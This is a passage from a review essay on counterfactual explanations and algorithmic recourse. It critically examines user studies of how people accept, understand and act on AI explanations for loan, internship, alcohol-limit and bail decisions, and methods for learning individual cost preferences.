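Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether each plan was a reasonable explanation for the rejection and whether they would carry it out to get the loan. The researchers treat the first rating as a measure of acceptance. They removed 72 plans that included a change the participant called impossible, which left 1,738.

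Acceptance was unrelated to the number of changes (p = 1.00) or their total size (p = 0.347). Willingness to act fell as the changes grew, then levelled off (p < 0.001 for both number and total size). Willingness averaged about 2.6, where 4 was neutral, and acceptance averaged about 3.3.

Tominaga and colleagues conclude that the usual distance measures do not capture which suggestions people will accept, and capture which ones they will act on only up to a point. The second result partly supports methods that minimize distance, because people were most willing to act on small changes. Distance was of little use for choosing between two large changes.

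This matters for realistic explanations, which are usually further from the facts than minimal ones. Choosing a more typical counterfactual over the closest one may make people less willing to act if the closest one is a small change, but may make little difference if it is already a large change. We can't tell from the experiment whether realism itself makes people more willing, because every plan matched a real person's profile.

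### Why small changes did not convince people

Some participants doubted that a small change could explain the refusal. One, told to go from a junior college education to a university degree, wrote "That's it?" and rated the plan 2 for acceptance. Another gave a 1 to a plan that only added some teleworking. By contrast, a participant whose plan had ten changes, including promotion from employee to president, wrote "The career is too different" and rated it 7.

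Tominaga and colleagues take such comments to mean that people are sceptical of very small changes and accept large ones as evidence of their own shortcomings. But acceptance did not rise with distance, as it would have if most people had reacted this way, so the comments explain some individual ratings but not the overall result.

The sceptics were also right. The imaginary lender's only rule, which the researchers never disclosed, was to reject any loan worth more than a quarter of the applicant's income. Someone who earned 4.5 million yen and asked for 1.5 million could borrow only 1.125 million. They would have needed an income of 6 million to get the full loan.

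The researchers chose ideal profiles from people whose incomes were high enough to meet this rule, but left income out of the profiles because otherwise every plan would have recommended increasing it. The plans therefore listed every difference between the participant and a successful applicant except income, the only one that affected the decision. Someone who followed the teleworking plan without earning more would have been refused again.

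This makes the result for acceptance hard to interpret. The change in a one-change plan often had nothing to do with the refusal, while a plan with ten changes was more likely to include something that usually comes with a higher income, such as a promotion. Small changes might be more convincing when they address the real reason for a decision.

The instructions may also have made large changes more acceptable. The researchers told participants that the AI was proposing plans with minimal costs, although they had picked three of the five plans at random. A participant who believed the instructions and saw a plan with ten changes could reasonably conclude that they were far from qualifying. One participant wrote, "Because I realize how much I'm not enough".

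Some of the features probably seemed irrelevant to a loan, such as whether the applicant used Facebook or LinkedIn. Ito, Tominaga and Kurashima (2025), in *Evaluation Functions of Algorithmic Recourse Incorporating Feature Selection*, tested a measure that keeps irrelevant features unchanged. They identified these features by their correlation with the decision, by their importance in predicting it, or by asking users. In data from a loan experiment, suggestions that did well on the measure were more acceptable. Asking users was a particularly effective way to identify the irrelevant features.

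It makes sense that these reports worked well, since someone who thinks teleworking has nothing to do with loans is unlikely to accept it as the reason for a refusal. But users can be wrong about what a model uses. In the earlier example of a model that rewards extra phone numbers, applicants would probably call that feature irrelevant, and an explanation that left it unchanged would hide the model's fault.

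### Measuring effort instead of distance

Tominaga and colleagues also found that participants differed significantly in how readily they accepted plans and how willing they were to act on them. A standard distance measure can't reflect such differences, because it gives the same change the same score for everyone. Some researchers therefore replace distance with a cost function, which estimates how much effort a change would take.

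Yadav, Hase and Bansal (2021), in *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users with Uncertain Cost Functions*, assume that each person has their own cost function and that the method doesn't know it. Their method generates many possible cost functions and looks for a set of suggestions, S, that contains at least one cheap option under most of them. It minimizes the expected minimum cost (EMC):

EMC(S) = average over the possible cost functions of (cost of the cheapest suggestion in S)

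Suppose half of all applicants find it easy to repay 5,000 of debt (a difficulty of 0.2) but hard to earn 5,000 more (0.9), and the other half find the reverse. Either suggestion alone has an average difficulty of (0.2 + 0.9)/2 = 0.55. If the lender offers both, each applicant can choose the easier one, and the average falls to 0.2 even if the lender doesn't know which change each applicant finds easier.

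In simulations, the share of satisfied users was up to 26 percentage points higher with this method than with strong existing methods. Yadav and colleagues counted a user as satisfied if the difficulty of a suggested change was below a threshold. They assumed how difficult changes would be for the simulated users, for instance that a change is harder if it takes more steps. They also asked people to compare the suggestions, which is better evidence. People preferred the new method's suggestions 57% of the time and the strongest competitor's 25% of the time, but this doesn't show that they would carry out either.

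Researchers can also learn costs from human judgements. People find it hard to say that one change takes 0.2 units of effort and another 0.9, but they can usually say which of two changes is harder. The Bradley-Terry model turns such comparisons into a score for each change. If c_i and c_j are the scores of changes i and j, the model assumes that:

P(someone judges i harder than j) = c_i / (c_i + c_j)

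Suppose 75 of 100 people say that earning 5,000 more is harder than repaying 5,000, and 60 of 100 say that repaying 5,000 is harder than moving to a cheaper flat. The first result makes the score for income three times the score for debt, since 75/25 = 3. The second makes the score for debt 1.5 times the score for moving. If moving has a score of 1, debt has 1.5 and income 4.5. The model then predicts that about 82% of people (4.5/5.5) would say that earning more is harder than moving, although nobody made that comparison.

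These scores measure how consistently people rank the changes, which is not quite the same as effort. If 99 of 100 people agree that repaying 6,000 is harder than repaying 5,000, the scores differ by a factor of 99, even though repaying 6,000 does not take 99 times the effort.

The scores can also hide disagreement. In the example where half of all applicants find it easier to change their debt and half find it easier to change their income, each change would win half of the comparisons. Both would get the same score, implying that they are equally hard, although no applicant thinks so. Yadav and colleagues make a similar objection to earlier work by Rawal and Lakkaraju, who used comparisons from simulated users to learn one cost function for everyone.

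Another difficulty is the number of comparisons. The 16 features in the car loan experiment form 120 pairs. Asking about four sizes of change for each feature would produce 64 changes and 2,016 pairs. The model can estimate scores without data on every pair, but the estimates are unreliable if people have compared each change only a few times.

*An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse* (Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues, 2026) proposes four metrics to check whether popular cost functions meet the minimum requirements for measuring distance meaningfully. Bradley-Terry methods did best, but only when language models supplied extra comparisons.

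This suggests that a shortage of comparisons had limited these methods, and it gives designers a better starting point than raw distance. But a language model can estimate only which changes are usually hard, unless someone describes the applicant's circumstances. Asking applicants what they can change avoids this problem.

### Planning a second application

Even a good estimate of how hard a change would be may leave out something that matters to the applicant. Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, tested what happens when an explanation method lacks such information. Participants acted as career counsellors for students who had been turned down for internships. Each student's résumé showed zero to five stars for each of four skills. Participants could choose up to four courses over three semesters, and each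 course added one star to a skill.

Participants aimed to get each student accepted in as few semesters as possible, because the students were struggling to pay their rent. Participants earned a larger bonus for faster plans, and nothing if the application failed. The model accepted or rejected students based only on their skills, so neither the model nor the explanations reflected the urgency or the course timetable.

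The first experiment compared a counterfactual with reason codes, which are a ranked list of the features that matter most to a decision. The counterfactual showed the nearest résumé that the model would accept. The reason codes listed the three most important skills, but not how many stars the student needed.

The closest résumé is not always the quickest to reach. The model gave the four skills weights of 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose a student needs 2.1 more points. Two courses in the first skill and one in the second give 2 × 0.8 + 0.5 = 2.1 points. But if the timetable offers courses in the first skill only in the second and third semesters, one in each, this plan takes three semesters. One course in the first skill and three in the second give 0.8 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.3 points. This plan has four courses instead of three, but the student can finish it a semester earlier if the timetable offers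 enough courses in the second skill.

Upadhyay and colleagues used two kinds of timetable. A student could follow the counterfactual in two semesters with a compatible timetable but needed three with a conflicting one, although another plan would have taken two. The second experiment replaced the counterfactual with bars showing how important each skill was, and the third used two counterfactuals instead of one. Each analysis included about 100 people, who used both kinds of explanation. In the table, the second figure in each pair is for reason codes.

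| Compared with reason codes | Applications accepted | Semesters, compatible timetable | Semesters, conflicting timetable | Preferred to reason codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual | 78.5% / 77.2% | 2.00 / 2.08 | 2.90 / 2.47 | 74% |
| Importance bars | 81.0% / 79.2% | 2.09 / 2.06 | 2.62 / 2.52 | 76% |
| Two counterfactuals | 88.1% / 72.3% | 2.00 / 2.01 | 2.95 / 2.36 | 75% |

Successful plans took two or three semesters. With the conflicting timetable, about 90% of successful plans based on the counterfactual took three semesters (calculated from the average of 2.90), compared with about 47% for reason codes. Most participants who saw a counterfactual followed it closely. When describing how they chose courses, they mentioned time less often than those who had used reason codes. About three quarters preferred the counterfactual, although it led to slower plans when the timetable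 conflicted.

Two counterfactuals helped when one suited the timetable. In a third condition, where a student could complete one counterfactual in two semesters and the other only in three, successful plans took an average of 2.13 semesters, compared with 2.34 for reason codes. This fits Yadav and colleagues' idea that a set of suggestions needs only one good option. When neither option suited the timetable, some participants felt they had to follow one anyway.

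Upadhyay and colleagues give the most weight to speed under the conflicting timetable, because real applicants usually have circumstances that a model doesn't account for. But they measured speed only for successful plans. In the third experiment, about 12% of plans based on two counterfactuals failed, compared with about 28% of those based on reason codes. A student who spends two semesters on courses and is rejected again may be worse off than one who needs three semesters and gets the internship.

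The task also made reason codes easier to use than they would be for a loan. The students needed at least three more stars and could take only four courses, so participants knew roughly how much change was needed and only had to decide where to make it. A loan applicant told only that their debt is too high doesn't know whether to repay 1,000 or 10,000.

Not everyone followed the counterfactuals. Each one was correct and within the four-course limit, so choosing every course it called for would have got the student accepted. The 21.5% of plans that failed in the first experiment must have left out at least one of these courses. Some participants said they had replaced a late course with earlier ones to save time. So people were willing to depart from advice that didn't suit the student, but a single counterfactual did little to help them find an alternative that worked.

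### Willingness and action

These experiments came closer to measuring action than ratings do, but the participants were clicking to choose courses for imaginary students, so they didn't have to attend the courses as real students would.

People may also believe that they know what to do when they don't. *ACTER* (2024) describes a method that explains a failure by showing how different earlier actions would have prevented it. In its user study of simulated highway car crashes, participants rated these explanations as significantly more actionable than explanations that suggested no action (p = 0.0465). But participants given the new explanations identified the correct action in 42.59% of test cases, compared with 42.22% for those given the explanations that suggested no action.

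*ACTER*'s result does not hold for every kind of counterfactual. *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) reports preliminary results from an experiment that measured how actionable people found explanations and how well they did on a test of what to change. Shapley explanations, which are scores that divide a prediction among the features, made people feel better able to act but did not improve their test results much. Counterfactuals improved both, but they also made people significantly worse at applying what they had learned to other cases, perhaps because they drew attention only to the features that could be changed.

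People who intend to make a suggested change may still not make it. Participants in the car loan study said whether they would carry out a plan, but they were paid 100 yen for taking part and no loan was at stake. This could have biased their answers in either direction. They could promise to work longer hours without having to do it, but they also had little reason to promise a career change for a hypothetical car. One participant wrote "I don't want to change various things just to apply for a loan", and someone who needed a car to get to work might have answered differently. Langer and Valera suspect that actionable explanations matter more to people facing a real decision.

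A suggested change also doesn't specify an action. As Barocas and colleagues point out, someone who needs a higher income could look for a new job, ask for a raise or work more hours. An applicant may agree to "earn 5,000 more" and then find that none of these is possible. Other changes happen without a decision. A participant whose plan required a longer time in the same job wrote "All I have to do is wait a little". If this participant stayed another year, a researcher could not conclude that the explanation was the reason.

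To find out whether explanations change what people do, researchers would have to follow refused applicants for months and compare those who received different explanations. None of these experiments did so. Such a study should also record what happens to applicants who make the suggested change and apply again. Langer and Valera warn that people may react especially badly if they follow the advice and the lender still refuses them.

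## How knowledge, role and the kind of feature change the response

Whether people can understand and use an explanation depends on what they know about the subject, what they want the explanation for, and whether the changed feature has two possible values or hundreds. The experiments on these differences are only indirect evidence about realism, because none of them varied the realism of the altered case while keeping everything else the same. The closest to a direct test are two experiments with an app whose explanations contradicted what people know about alcohol.

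### Familiar and unfamiliar subjects

Someone who knows a subject may get more out of an explanation, or may need it less. In *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, Celar and Byrne (2023) compared a familiar subject with an unfamiliar one in four experiments. The samples add up to 720 people, although the total in the abstract is 731.

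In the familiar version, participants saw 16 decisions by an app that judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app used the person's weight, gender, units of alcohol, drinking time and whether they had eaten. Some participants read counterfactual explanations, for example that a man would have been over the limit if he had drunk on an empty stomach. Others read causal explanations, for example that he was under the limit because he drank on a full stomach.

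The unfamiliar version kept the numbers in each case and the rule behind them, but changed the labels. Units of alcohol became pH, drinking time became exposure time, and the app judged whether a chemical was safe to handle. Any difference between the versions must therefore come from what people knew or assumed about the subject.

In the first experiment, 177 people rated how helpful each explanation was and then predicted the app's decisions in 16 new cases without explanations. They rated counterfactual explanations as more helpful than causal ones (p < .001), and explanations about alcohol as more helpful than those about chemicals (p < .001). They predicted 66% of the alcohol decisions correctly and 56% of the chemical ones, where guessing would give 50%. Their predictions were no more accurate with counterfactual explanations than with causal ones (p = .71).

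In the second experiment, participants imagined that each new case described them and said whether they would be prepared to drive or to handle the chemical. Two further experiments repeated these tasks with an app that always gave the wrong answer and a matching explanation, for example that a person would have been over the limit if they had drunk less. The table shows how often participants' answers agreed with the app's decision.

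| Task and app | Alcohol | Chemicals |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a correct app | 66% | 56% |
| Predicting a reversed app | 42% | 52% |
| Own decision after a correct app | 63% | 57% |
| Own decision after a reversed app | 43% | 53% |

We can use these figures to estimate how much people learned from the app. Suppose that prior knowledge adds k percentage points to people's agreement with a correct app and takes k away from their agreement with a reversed one, while learning from the app's examples adds l points in both cases. For predictions about alcohol:

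50 + l + k = 66 and 50 + l − k = 42

This gives k = 12 and l = 4 for alcohol, and the same calculation gives k = 2 and l = 4 for chemicals. On this estimate, people learned equally little about both subjects, and did better on alcohol because of what they already knew. The calculation assumes that people learn as much from an app they think is wrong as from one they trust, which may not be true. But even if the estimate is only roughly right, people learned very little from 16 decisions with explanations, and a refused loan applicant usually gets only one.

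The reversed app also made people rate explanations about alcohol as much less helpful than explanations about chemicals. The subject accounted for 34% of the variation in ratings in one experiment and 40% in the other (partial η²). People also no longer preferred counterfactual explanations. This supports the view that people judge an explanation by how well it fits what they know. They could tell that drinking less would not put anyone over the limit, but had no such knowledge about pH.

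However, the altered cases were possible, since anyone can drink less. People had reason to doubt the "then" part of the explanation, and the app's decisions were wrong as well. The experiments therefore show that people with relevant knowledge reject a false causal claim, not that they prefer typical or achievable alternatives. They also suggest that people without such knowledge can easily be misled by a bad explanation. The Alien Zoo could not have shown this difference, because its invented subject was unfamiliar to everyone.

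### Yes-or-no changes, quantities and ranges

Most explanation methods treat a change from "no" to "yes" like a change in a number. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, tested whether people find such changes easier to understand than changes in quantity. In an earlier version of the alcohol task, 127 people predicted 40 decisions with feedback and then another 40 without. One group saw counterfactual explanations with the feedback, one saw causal explanations, and a control group saw only the decision. The team reported the experiment again as the first study in *Categorical and continuous features in counterfactual explanations of AI systems* (Warren, Byrne and Keane, 2023).

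For each case in the second half, the researchers told participants which feature to consider. Gender and stomach fullness each had two possible values, while weight and drinking time had dozens. Participants did best when they considered gender, scoring 0.96 standard deviations higher than with either weight or drinking time. With stomach fullness, they scored 0.44 standard deviations higher than with either of those two features. Accuracy rose from the first half to the second for gender and stomach fullness, but not for weight or drinking time.

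Warren and colleagues conclude that people understand explanations about categorical features more easily. But the pattern did not differ significantly between the three groups, including a control group that saw no explanations. In the first half, only gender had a clear advantage, and stomach fullness was no easier than the quantities.

How the researchers chose the cases may explain the result. A case counted as a gender case only if changing the person's gender would change the decision. The app's formula gives women a higher blood alcohol level than men who are otherwise the same, so every woman in these cases must have been over the limit and every man under it. A participant who noticed this could get every gender question right without looking at the other features. A similar shortcut worked for stomach fullness. Weight had no such shortcut, because someone who weighs 75 kilograms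 can be over or under the limit depending on the other four features.

There are still good reasons to expect yes-or-no changes to be easier to imagine. A yes-or-no feature has only one alternative value, while a debt of 20,000 could have been any other amount. The students in Kahneman and Tversky's study also never replaced one arbitrary value with another when they imagined how an accident might have been avoided. A reader told that owning a home helps has learned a simple rule, but one told that a debt of 15,000 would have been low enough still doesn't know how the limit depends on income.

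Warren's doctoral thesis, *User-centred Counterfactual Explanations for Explainable AI* (2024), reports the categorical advantage in this experiment and two others, which had 136 and 211 participants. It also proposes a method that ensures explanations refer to categorical features. Such a method could make an explanation easier to understand but less realistic. For our loan applicant, "if you had owned your home" is easy to imagine but far harder to carry out than repaying 5,000. In the alcohol task, gender was the easiest feature to use, but people could not change it before driving home.

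A designer can also turn a quantity into a category, for example by telling applicants to improve their credit score from "bad" to "good" rather than from 3.4 to 4.6. The advice is easier to remember, but applicants can't tell from it how much their score has to rise.

Another option is to give a range for each feature, chosen so that every combination of values within the ranges leads to the desired outcome. In the house-price experiment by Röber and colleagues, each range covered 10% of the spread of a feature's values. For our applicant, the method might suggest an income of 40,000 to 42,000 and a debt of 13,000 to 15,000. Even the least favourable combination, 40,000 and 15,000, gives a result of exactly 25,000. The middle of the ranges gives 27,000, so the typical suggestion is further from the applicant's actual case than the closest counterfactual is.

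Ranges show readers that no single value is special, but they don't show how the features interact. With an income of 42,000, the applicant could owe as much as 17,000, which is outside the suggested range. This may be one reason the people who saw ranges were no better than anyone else at predicting the AI's output. Röber and colleagues applied the same limits on realism to both kinds of counterfactual, such as keeping the postcode fixed, so the comparison can't measure the effect of those limits.

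Knowledge of the subject did not explain the benefit of ranges either. People who saw ranges still estimated prices better than the control group after the researchers accounted for who had recently bought or considered buying a house. Men made larger errors than women and relied less on the AI, and none of the background information the researchers collected explained why.

### Preferring an explanation and predicting the system

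In the first experiment on the alcohol and chemical apps, people found counterfactual explanations more helpful but predicted no better with them. The study of 127 people had a similar result. The table shows the share of correct predictions across both halves, and ratings of satisfaction and trust on scales from 8 to 40.

| Group | Correct predictions | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
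| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Decision only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

People who saw counterfactual explanations were significantly more satisfied and trusting than those who saw causal ones, but not significantly more accurate. They were significantly more accurate than the control group, but not significantly more satisfied or trusting. So a gap between liking and accuracy doesn't always mean that people like an explanation without learning from it.

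The difference in accuracy between counterfactual and causal explanations may also be real but small. It was about 0.25 standard deviations, compared with 0.76 for satisfaction and 0.88 for trust. With about 42 people in each group, an experiment would detect a true difference of that size only about one time in five. Warren's thesis concludes from all three experiments that counterfactual explanations are slightly better. People's preference for counterfactuals is much larger than any gain in accuracy, but the evidence does not show that the two kinds are equally informative.

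The paper appears to understate the benefit over the control group, giving an effect size of 0.22 when its averages and standard deviations imply about 0.57. In percentage terms the benefit is still modest, at fewer than five extra correct answers in 100.

Celar (2023) concludes in *Explanations and Familiarity in XAI*, a thesis on the alcohol and chemical experiments, that the gap disappears when people make their own decisions. In the second experiment, people who had seen counterfactual explanations agreed with the correct app more often than those who had seen causal ones (p < .03). They also tended to rate the explanations as more helpful, but that difference was not quite significant (p = .068).

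But agreement with the app is an imperfect measure of understanding in this study. The app would have judged it safe to go ahead in half of the new cases and unsafe in the other half. Agreeing therefore meant being prepared to drive or to handle the chemical in the safe cases, and refusing in the unsafe ones. The published confidence intervals imply that the counterfactual group agreed with the app about 15 percentage points more often in the safe cases and about 8 points less often in the unsafe ones, so it was more willing to go ahead in both kinds of case.

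Celar and Byrne suggest that people learn more from an explanation that mentions a bad outcome. Counterfactual explanations mention one when the actual outcome was good, and causal explanations mention one when it was bad. If this is right, a refused applicant might learn more from being told why the lender refused than from being told what would have led to approval. Counterfactual explanations may instead have made people less cautious. The net gain was only about 3.5 percentage points, and it came with a greater willingness to drive when over the limit.

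Other evidence suggests that counterfactual explanations can persuade people. Dai (2025), in *How People Understand Causal and Counterfactual Explanations*, reports 13 experiments with 2,756 people. Five of the experiments concerned risky choices in which people's decisions usually depend on how the options are worded. When an AI system proposed the less usual choice, people switched to it if they received a counterfactual explanation. Without one, they switched less readily for an AI than for a human expert. This shows that the explanation affected people's choices, but not that they understood the system better.

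### What the reader is trying to do

In most tests of understanding, people predict a decision from the facts, but a refused applicant starts with the decision and wants to know what caused it. Psychologists call the second task diagnosis. In our example, prediction means working out that someone who earns 40,000 and owes 12,000 will get the loan. Diagnosis might mean working out that someone who earns 40,000 and was refused must owe more than 15,000.

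In two of the experiments, Dai found that people's accuracy differed between predicting effects from causes and diagnosing causes from effects. A method that does well on one test may therefore do less well on the other, and testing only prediction can miss what an applicant most wants to know.

The same two experiments compared counterfactual explanations with prefactual ones, which concern the future. Both kinds helped people understand a simulated app equally well, and people were equally satisfied with them. Changing "if you had owed 15,000" to "if you owe 15,000 next time" may therefore make little difference to understanding. The experiments did not test whether this change makes people more willing to repay the debt.

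In six experiments on choosing between explanations, Dai also found that people preferred an explanation that pointed to something controllable, such as a disease that doctors can treat, over one that did not, such as a disease with no known treatment. But they preferred a simple explanation without a controllable element to a complex explanation with one. These were causal explanations, so the result only suggests that people might also give up some actionability for simplicity in a counterfactual explanation.

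Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025), in *From Facts to Foils*, asked when people want a counterfactual explanation rather than a causal one. They showed 17 people, recruited through personal contacts, six scenes in which an automated home or office did something confusing. In one scene, the lights were at 70% brightness. The causal explanation was that only one person was in the room. The counterfactual was that the lights would be at 100% if a device were connected to the projector. Participants ranked the two explanations and the option of no explanation.

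Participants had no clear favourite between causal and counterfactual explanations. They rated the language of causal explanations much higher (4.24 against 2.94 out of 5), but the content of counterfactual ones slightly higher (3.65 against 3.53). They tended to prefer counterfactuals when they wanted to change the situation and the explanation suggested something they could do. People who had said at the start that they liked short explanations and solutions also tended to prefer counterfactuals, while those who liked longer explanations and reasons preferred causal ones.

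Causal explanations were more popular under time pressure. But they were most popular in the first two scenes, so participants may have come to like counterfactuals more as they got used to them. With only 17 participants, all these patterns are tentative.

The program that wrote the counterfactuals used several findings from psychology to favour changes that a person could control and events that were recent or unusual. Trapp and colleagues did not compare it with a version that ignored these criteria, so we can't tell from the rankings whether the criteria made the explanations better. The link with actionability is more informative, but the scenes also differed in other ways.

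### Judges and things that did not happen

People who make decisions about others need different things from an explanation. In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022) interviewed eight sitting US state court judges while they decided whether to release defendants before trial. All worked in districts that use the Public Safety Assessment, which scores the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. It bases the scores on the defendant's age, current charge and record, and a separate table turns the scores into a recommendation.

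The judges read about invented defendants based on real cases, saw the tool's recommendation and made a decision. They then saw counterfactual explanations, which listed single details about the defendant that would have changed the recommendation if they had been different, such as one missed court date instead of two. The researchers hoped that judges would use these to see how sensitive the tool was to such changes. For example, a judge might trust a recommendation less if it depended on one old conviction, or ask what the conviction was for.

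All eight judges at first mistook the altered facts for real ones. Several asked which of the alternatives described the defendant, and one asked what the new pending charge was. When the researchers explained that nothing about the defendant had changed, the judges generally set the explanations aside and kept their decisions. The second group of four had received a live presentation on how to read and use the explanations. Nearly all of them could explain the idea correctly, but they responded the same way.

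One judge did describe a use for them. If a single change moved the recommendation by several steps, the judge would ask why the tool was so sensitive and might reconsider the decision. The judge could also imagine using an explanation in court to decide which parts of a defendant's history to ask the lawyers about.

Yacoby and colleagues attribute the judges' response to their training. Lawyers often ask whether an injury would have happened if the defendant had acted differently, but the explanations altered the defendant's record, which was already fixed. This is plausible, but the judges may also have had little reason to care how the tool worked. They had already made their decisions, mostly based on the charge and the defendant's history, so an explanation of the tool's score was unlikely to change them. One judge said they never looked at the tool's recommendations in court.

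Each altered record in the experiment differed from the real one in a single detail, and the researchers had removed self-contradictory combinations, so the alternatives were coherent and close to the facts. The experiment did not compare them with unrealistic alternatives. Their closeness and coherence may have made the misunderstanding more likely, because a record with one missed court date instead of two looks like a correction. A judge who made that mistake in a real case could detain someone for an offence that appears only in the explanation.

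## Designing and testing explanation methods

In *Counterfactuals in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Byrne (2019) recommended that designers who want explanations to suit people start with the alternatives people imagine for themselves. Byrne argued that some counterfactuals help people understand a system more than others do, and that research on the ones people create can help designers choose which to use.

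Experiments on "if only" thoughts suggest that a counterfactual explanation should change something the person could have controlled, especially an action. They also suggest that it should return unusual things to normal instead of replacing one arbitrary number with another.

Researchers have tested only parts of this advice. Warren and colleagues compared counterfactual explanations with causal ones, and changes to yes-or-no features with changes to quantities, but the evidence that either choice improves understanding is weak. The later Alien Zoo experiment compared explanations about better outcomes with explanations about worse ones. Trapp and colleagues' program favoured controllable and unusual events, but their study did not test whether this helped.

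A direct test would have one group imagine alternatives and measure whether a second group learns more from them than from the closest counterfactuals. The students who corrected misclassified digits produced suitable material, but the researchers did not show the corrections to anyone else as explanations.

The advice also doesn't specify whose thoughts a method should imitate. Readers and applicants may imagine different changes, and an explanation can be most useful when it suggests something the applicant would not have thought of. Research on human counterfactuals can therefore help a designer choose between true explanations, but the designer still has to search for them.

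### Different readers need different alternatives

*Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues, 2021) found that counterfactual explanations were unpopular unless they followed a negative outcome, such as a refused loan. Even people who want a counterfactual explanation may want it for different reasons, and the right kind of realism depends on the reason.

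Someone who wants the loan needs a change that they can make and that will still lead to approval once its side effects are taken into account. For our applicant, the best suggestion may be to return the car, even though owing nothing is neither close to their actual situation nor typical.

Someone contesting a decision may need a counterfactual that nobody could bring about. Suppose the lender's model subtracts 5,000 from the result of every applicant from one ethnic group. A member of this group who earns 45,000 and owes 20,000 gets a result of 20,000 instead of 25,000, so the model refuses the loan. Changing only the applicant's ethnicity reverses the decision, which shows that the model penalizes members of this group.

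A realism constraint could hide an ethnicity penalty. If people in the other ethnic group usually earn more, a method that looks for typical cases might change the ethnicity and also raise the income to 50,000. The reader then can't tell which change led to approval. A method that never changes ethnicity, because people can't change theirs, would not reveal the penalty.

Changing one feature can also miss discrimination. If a model does not use ethnicity but penalizes a postcode where most members of an ethnic group live, changing only an applicant's ethnicity will not reverse a refusal. An investigator would have to change the postcode too, or compare refusal rates between groups.

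An engineer looking for faults needs the strange cases that a density constraint removes, such as an applicant who would be approved if they listed two more phone numbers. Typical cases are also useful, because they show the model's decisions about the people it is likely to be used on.

Budde and colleagues similarly argue that counterfactual explanations produced without a causal model are mainly useful for auditing, and that advice must account for what else an action changes. A lender could therefore run separate searches and label the results, for example as "what you could do" and "what affected the decision". The labels matter because readers can misunderstand the purpose of an altered case, as the judges did when they mistook altered records for real ones.

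### Asking people what they can change

A lender's records don't show everything that limits an applicant. In an example from *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (De Toni, Viappiani and colleagues, 2022), a program advises someone to spend less, but a recent illness has left them with high medical bills. The program can't infer this from the person's profile, so somebody has to ask them about it.

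People seem willing to state their preferences. In *Towards User Guided Actionable Recourse*, Yetukuri, Hardy and Liu (2023) surveyed 40 people and found that 60% would rather give their preferences on individual features than receive one or more ready-made suggestions. The researchers call this an overwhelming majority, but with only 40 people, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 45% to 75%.

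*GAM Coach* (2023) describes an interactive tool that lets people state such preferences. The tool shows a refused applicant five plans at a time. The applicant can set an acceptable range for each feature, limit the number of changes and rate how hard each feature is to change. The tool multiplies a feature's distance by 0.1 if it is rated very easy to change, by 2 if hard and by 10 if very hard. It does not change features rated impossible.

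In the earlier example of weighted distances, a method would suggest that our applicant earn more (a distance of 0.625) rather than owe less (1). If the applicant marks income as hard to change, the distance for earning more doubles to 1.25, and the method suggests owing less instead. But the applicant can only repay 1,200 in a year or return the car and owe nothing. A single range of acceptable debts that covers both options would also include all the debts in between.

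The researchers asked people on Mechanical Turk to imagine that a lender had refused them a loan and to use the tool until they found a plan they liked. They analysed 41 people's answers. Participants' preferences differed widely. Nine of the chosen plans came from people who had marked the loan amount as impossible to change, and six came from people who had marked it as very easy to change. The chosen plans changed 2.11 features on average, and participants often said they chose a plan because its changes were small or within their control.

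Of the 41 participants, 33 chose plans that reflected their stated preferences and eight chose default plans. These counts may overstate the benefit of customization. Participants who disliked the first five plans had to generate more to continue, so many would have ended up with a later plan even if their preferences had not improved it. The study had no control group that received new plans without stating preferences.

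The tool also helped people notice problems with the model. Seven participants reported plans that made no sense to them, such as one that suggested borrowing 13 dollars more. Thirty-two people tried hypothetical values, and about 60% of the features they tried were not in the plans they had seen. Letting applicants experiment may therefore answer questions that a list of suggestions does not answer.

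*Understanding the User Perception and Experience of Interactive Algorithmic Recourse Customization* (Koh, Kim and Jo, 2024) compared two ways of stating preferences. Thirty people played refused applicants and used each of four versions of a tool twice. One version let them set limits, such as a maximum rise in income. Another let them weight each feature by how hard it was to change. The third allowed both, and the fourth allowed neither.

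Letting people state preferences of any kind helped them find suggestions they rated as more actionable and satisfying. Setting weights took more effort and caused more frustration than setting limits, but the resulting suggestions were of similar quality. Most participants wondered what the weights did. One complained that a suggestion still changed a feature they had given a weight of 10.

Participants found a useful suggestion in 55 of 60 tasks (91.67%) with limits, 54 of 60 (90%) with weights and 57 of 60 (95%) with both. These differences are too small to show that offering both works better.

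The complaint about weights illustrates a problem that Budde and colleagues describe. If people can only rank features by difficulty, a program may treat an impossible change as merely difficult and suggest it anyway. It seems best to ask first what the applicant can't change, and to make questions about difficulty optional. Budde and colleagues' simulations showed that strict limits will leave some people without a workable suggestion, and the lender should tell them when this happens.

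Another way to learn preferences is to ask people to choose between plans. De Toni and colleagues use each choice to update an estimate of how costly a person finds each change. Their formula for the cost of changing feature k is:

cost = w_k·|change in k| + Σ w_jk·s_j

Here w_k is how hard the person finds it to change feature k, s_j is the current value of a related feature j, and w_jk is the effect of that feature on the cost. Suppose getting a raise of 5,000 has a cost of 5, taking a course has a cost of 1, and taking the course first lowers the cost of the raise by 2. Taking the course first then costs 1 + 3 = 4, while getting the raise first costs 5 + 1 = 6. In tests on several datasets, the method found plans with costs up to 50% lower than those of plans from methods that ignore individual preferences.

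It is unclear how much guidance people want. In *Exploiting Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse*, Esfahani, De Toni and colleagues (2024) had 12 students try two interfaces. One guided them by proposing plans and asking for their opinion of each, and the other let them explore and modify plans freely. The ratings did not differ significantly. The researchers suggest that people liked the guided interface more the longer they spent on it, and the exploratory one less, but they base this on correlations from 12 people, and they print one correlation as 2.6, although a correlation can't be greater than 1. The participants' comments are more informative. Some enjoyed having more plans and control, while others found the choice confusing or slow.

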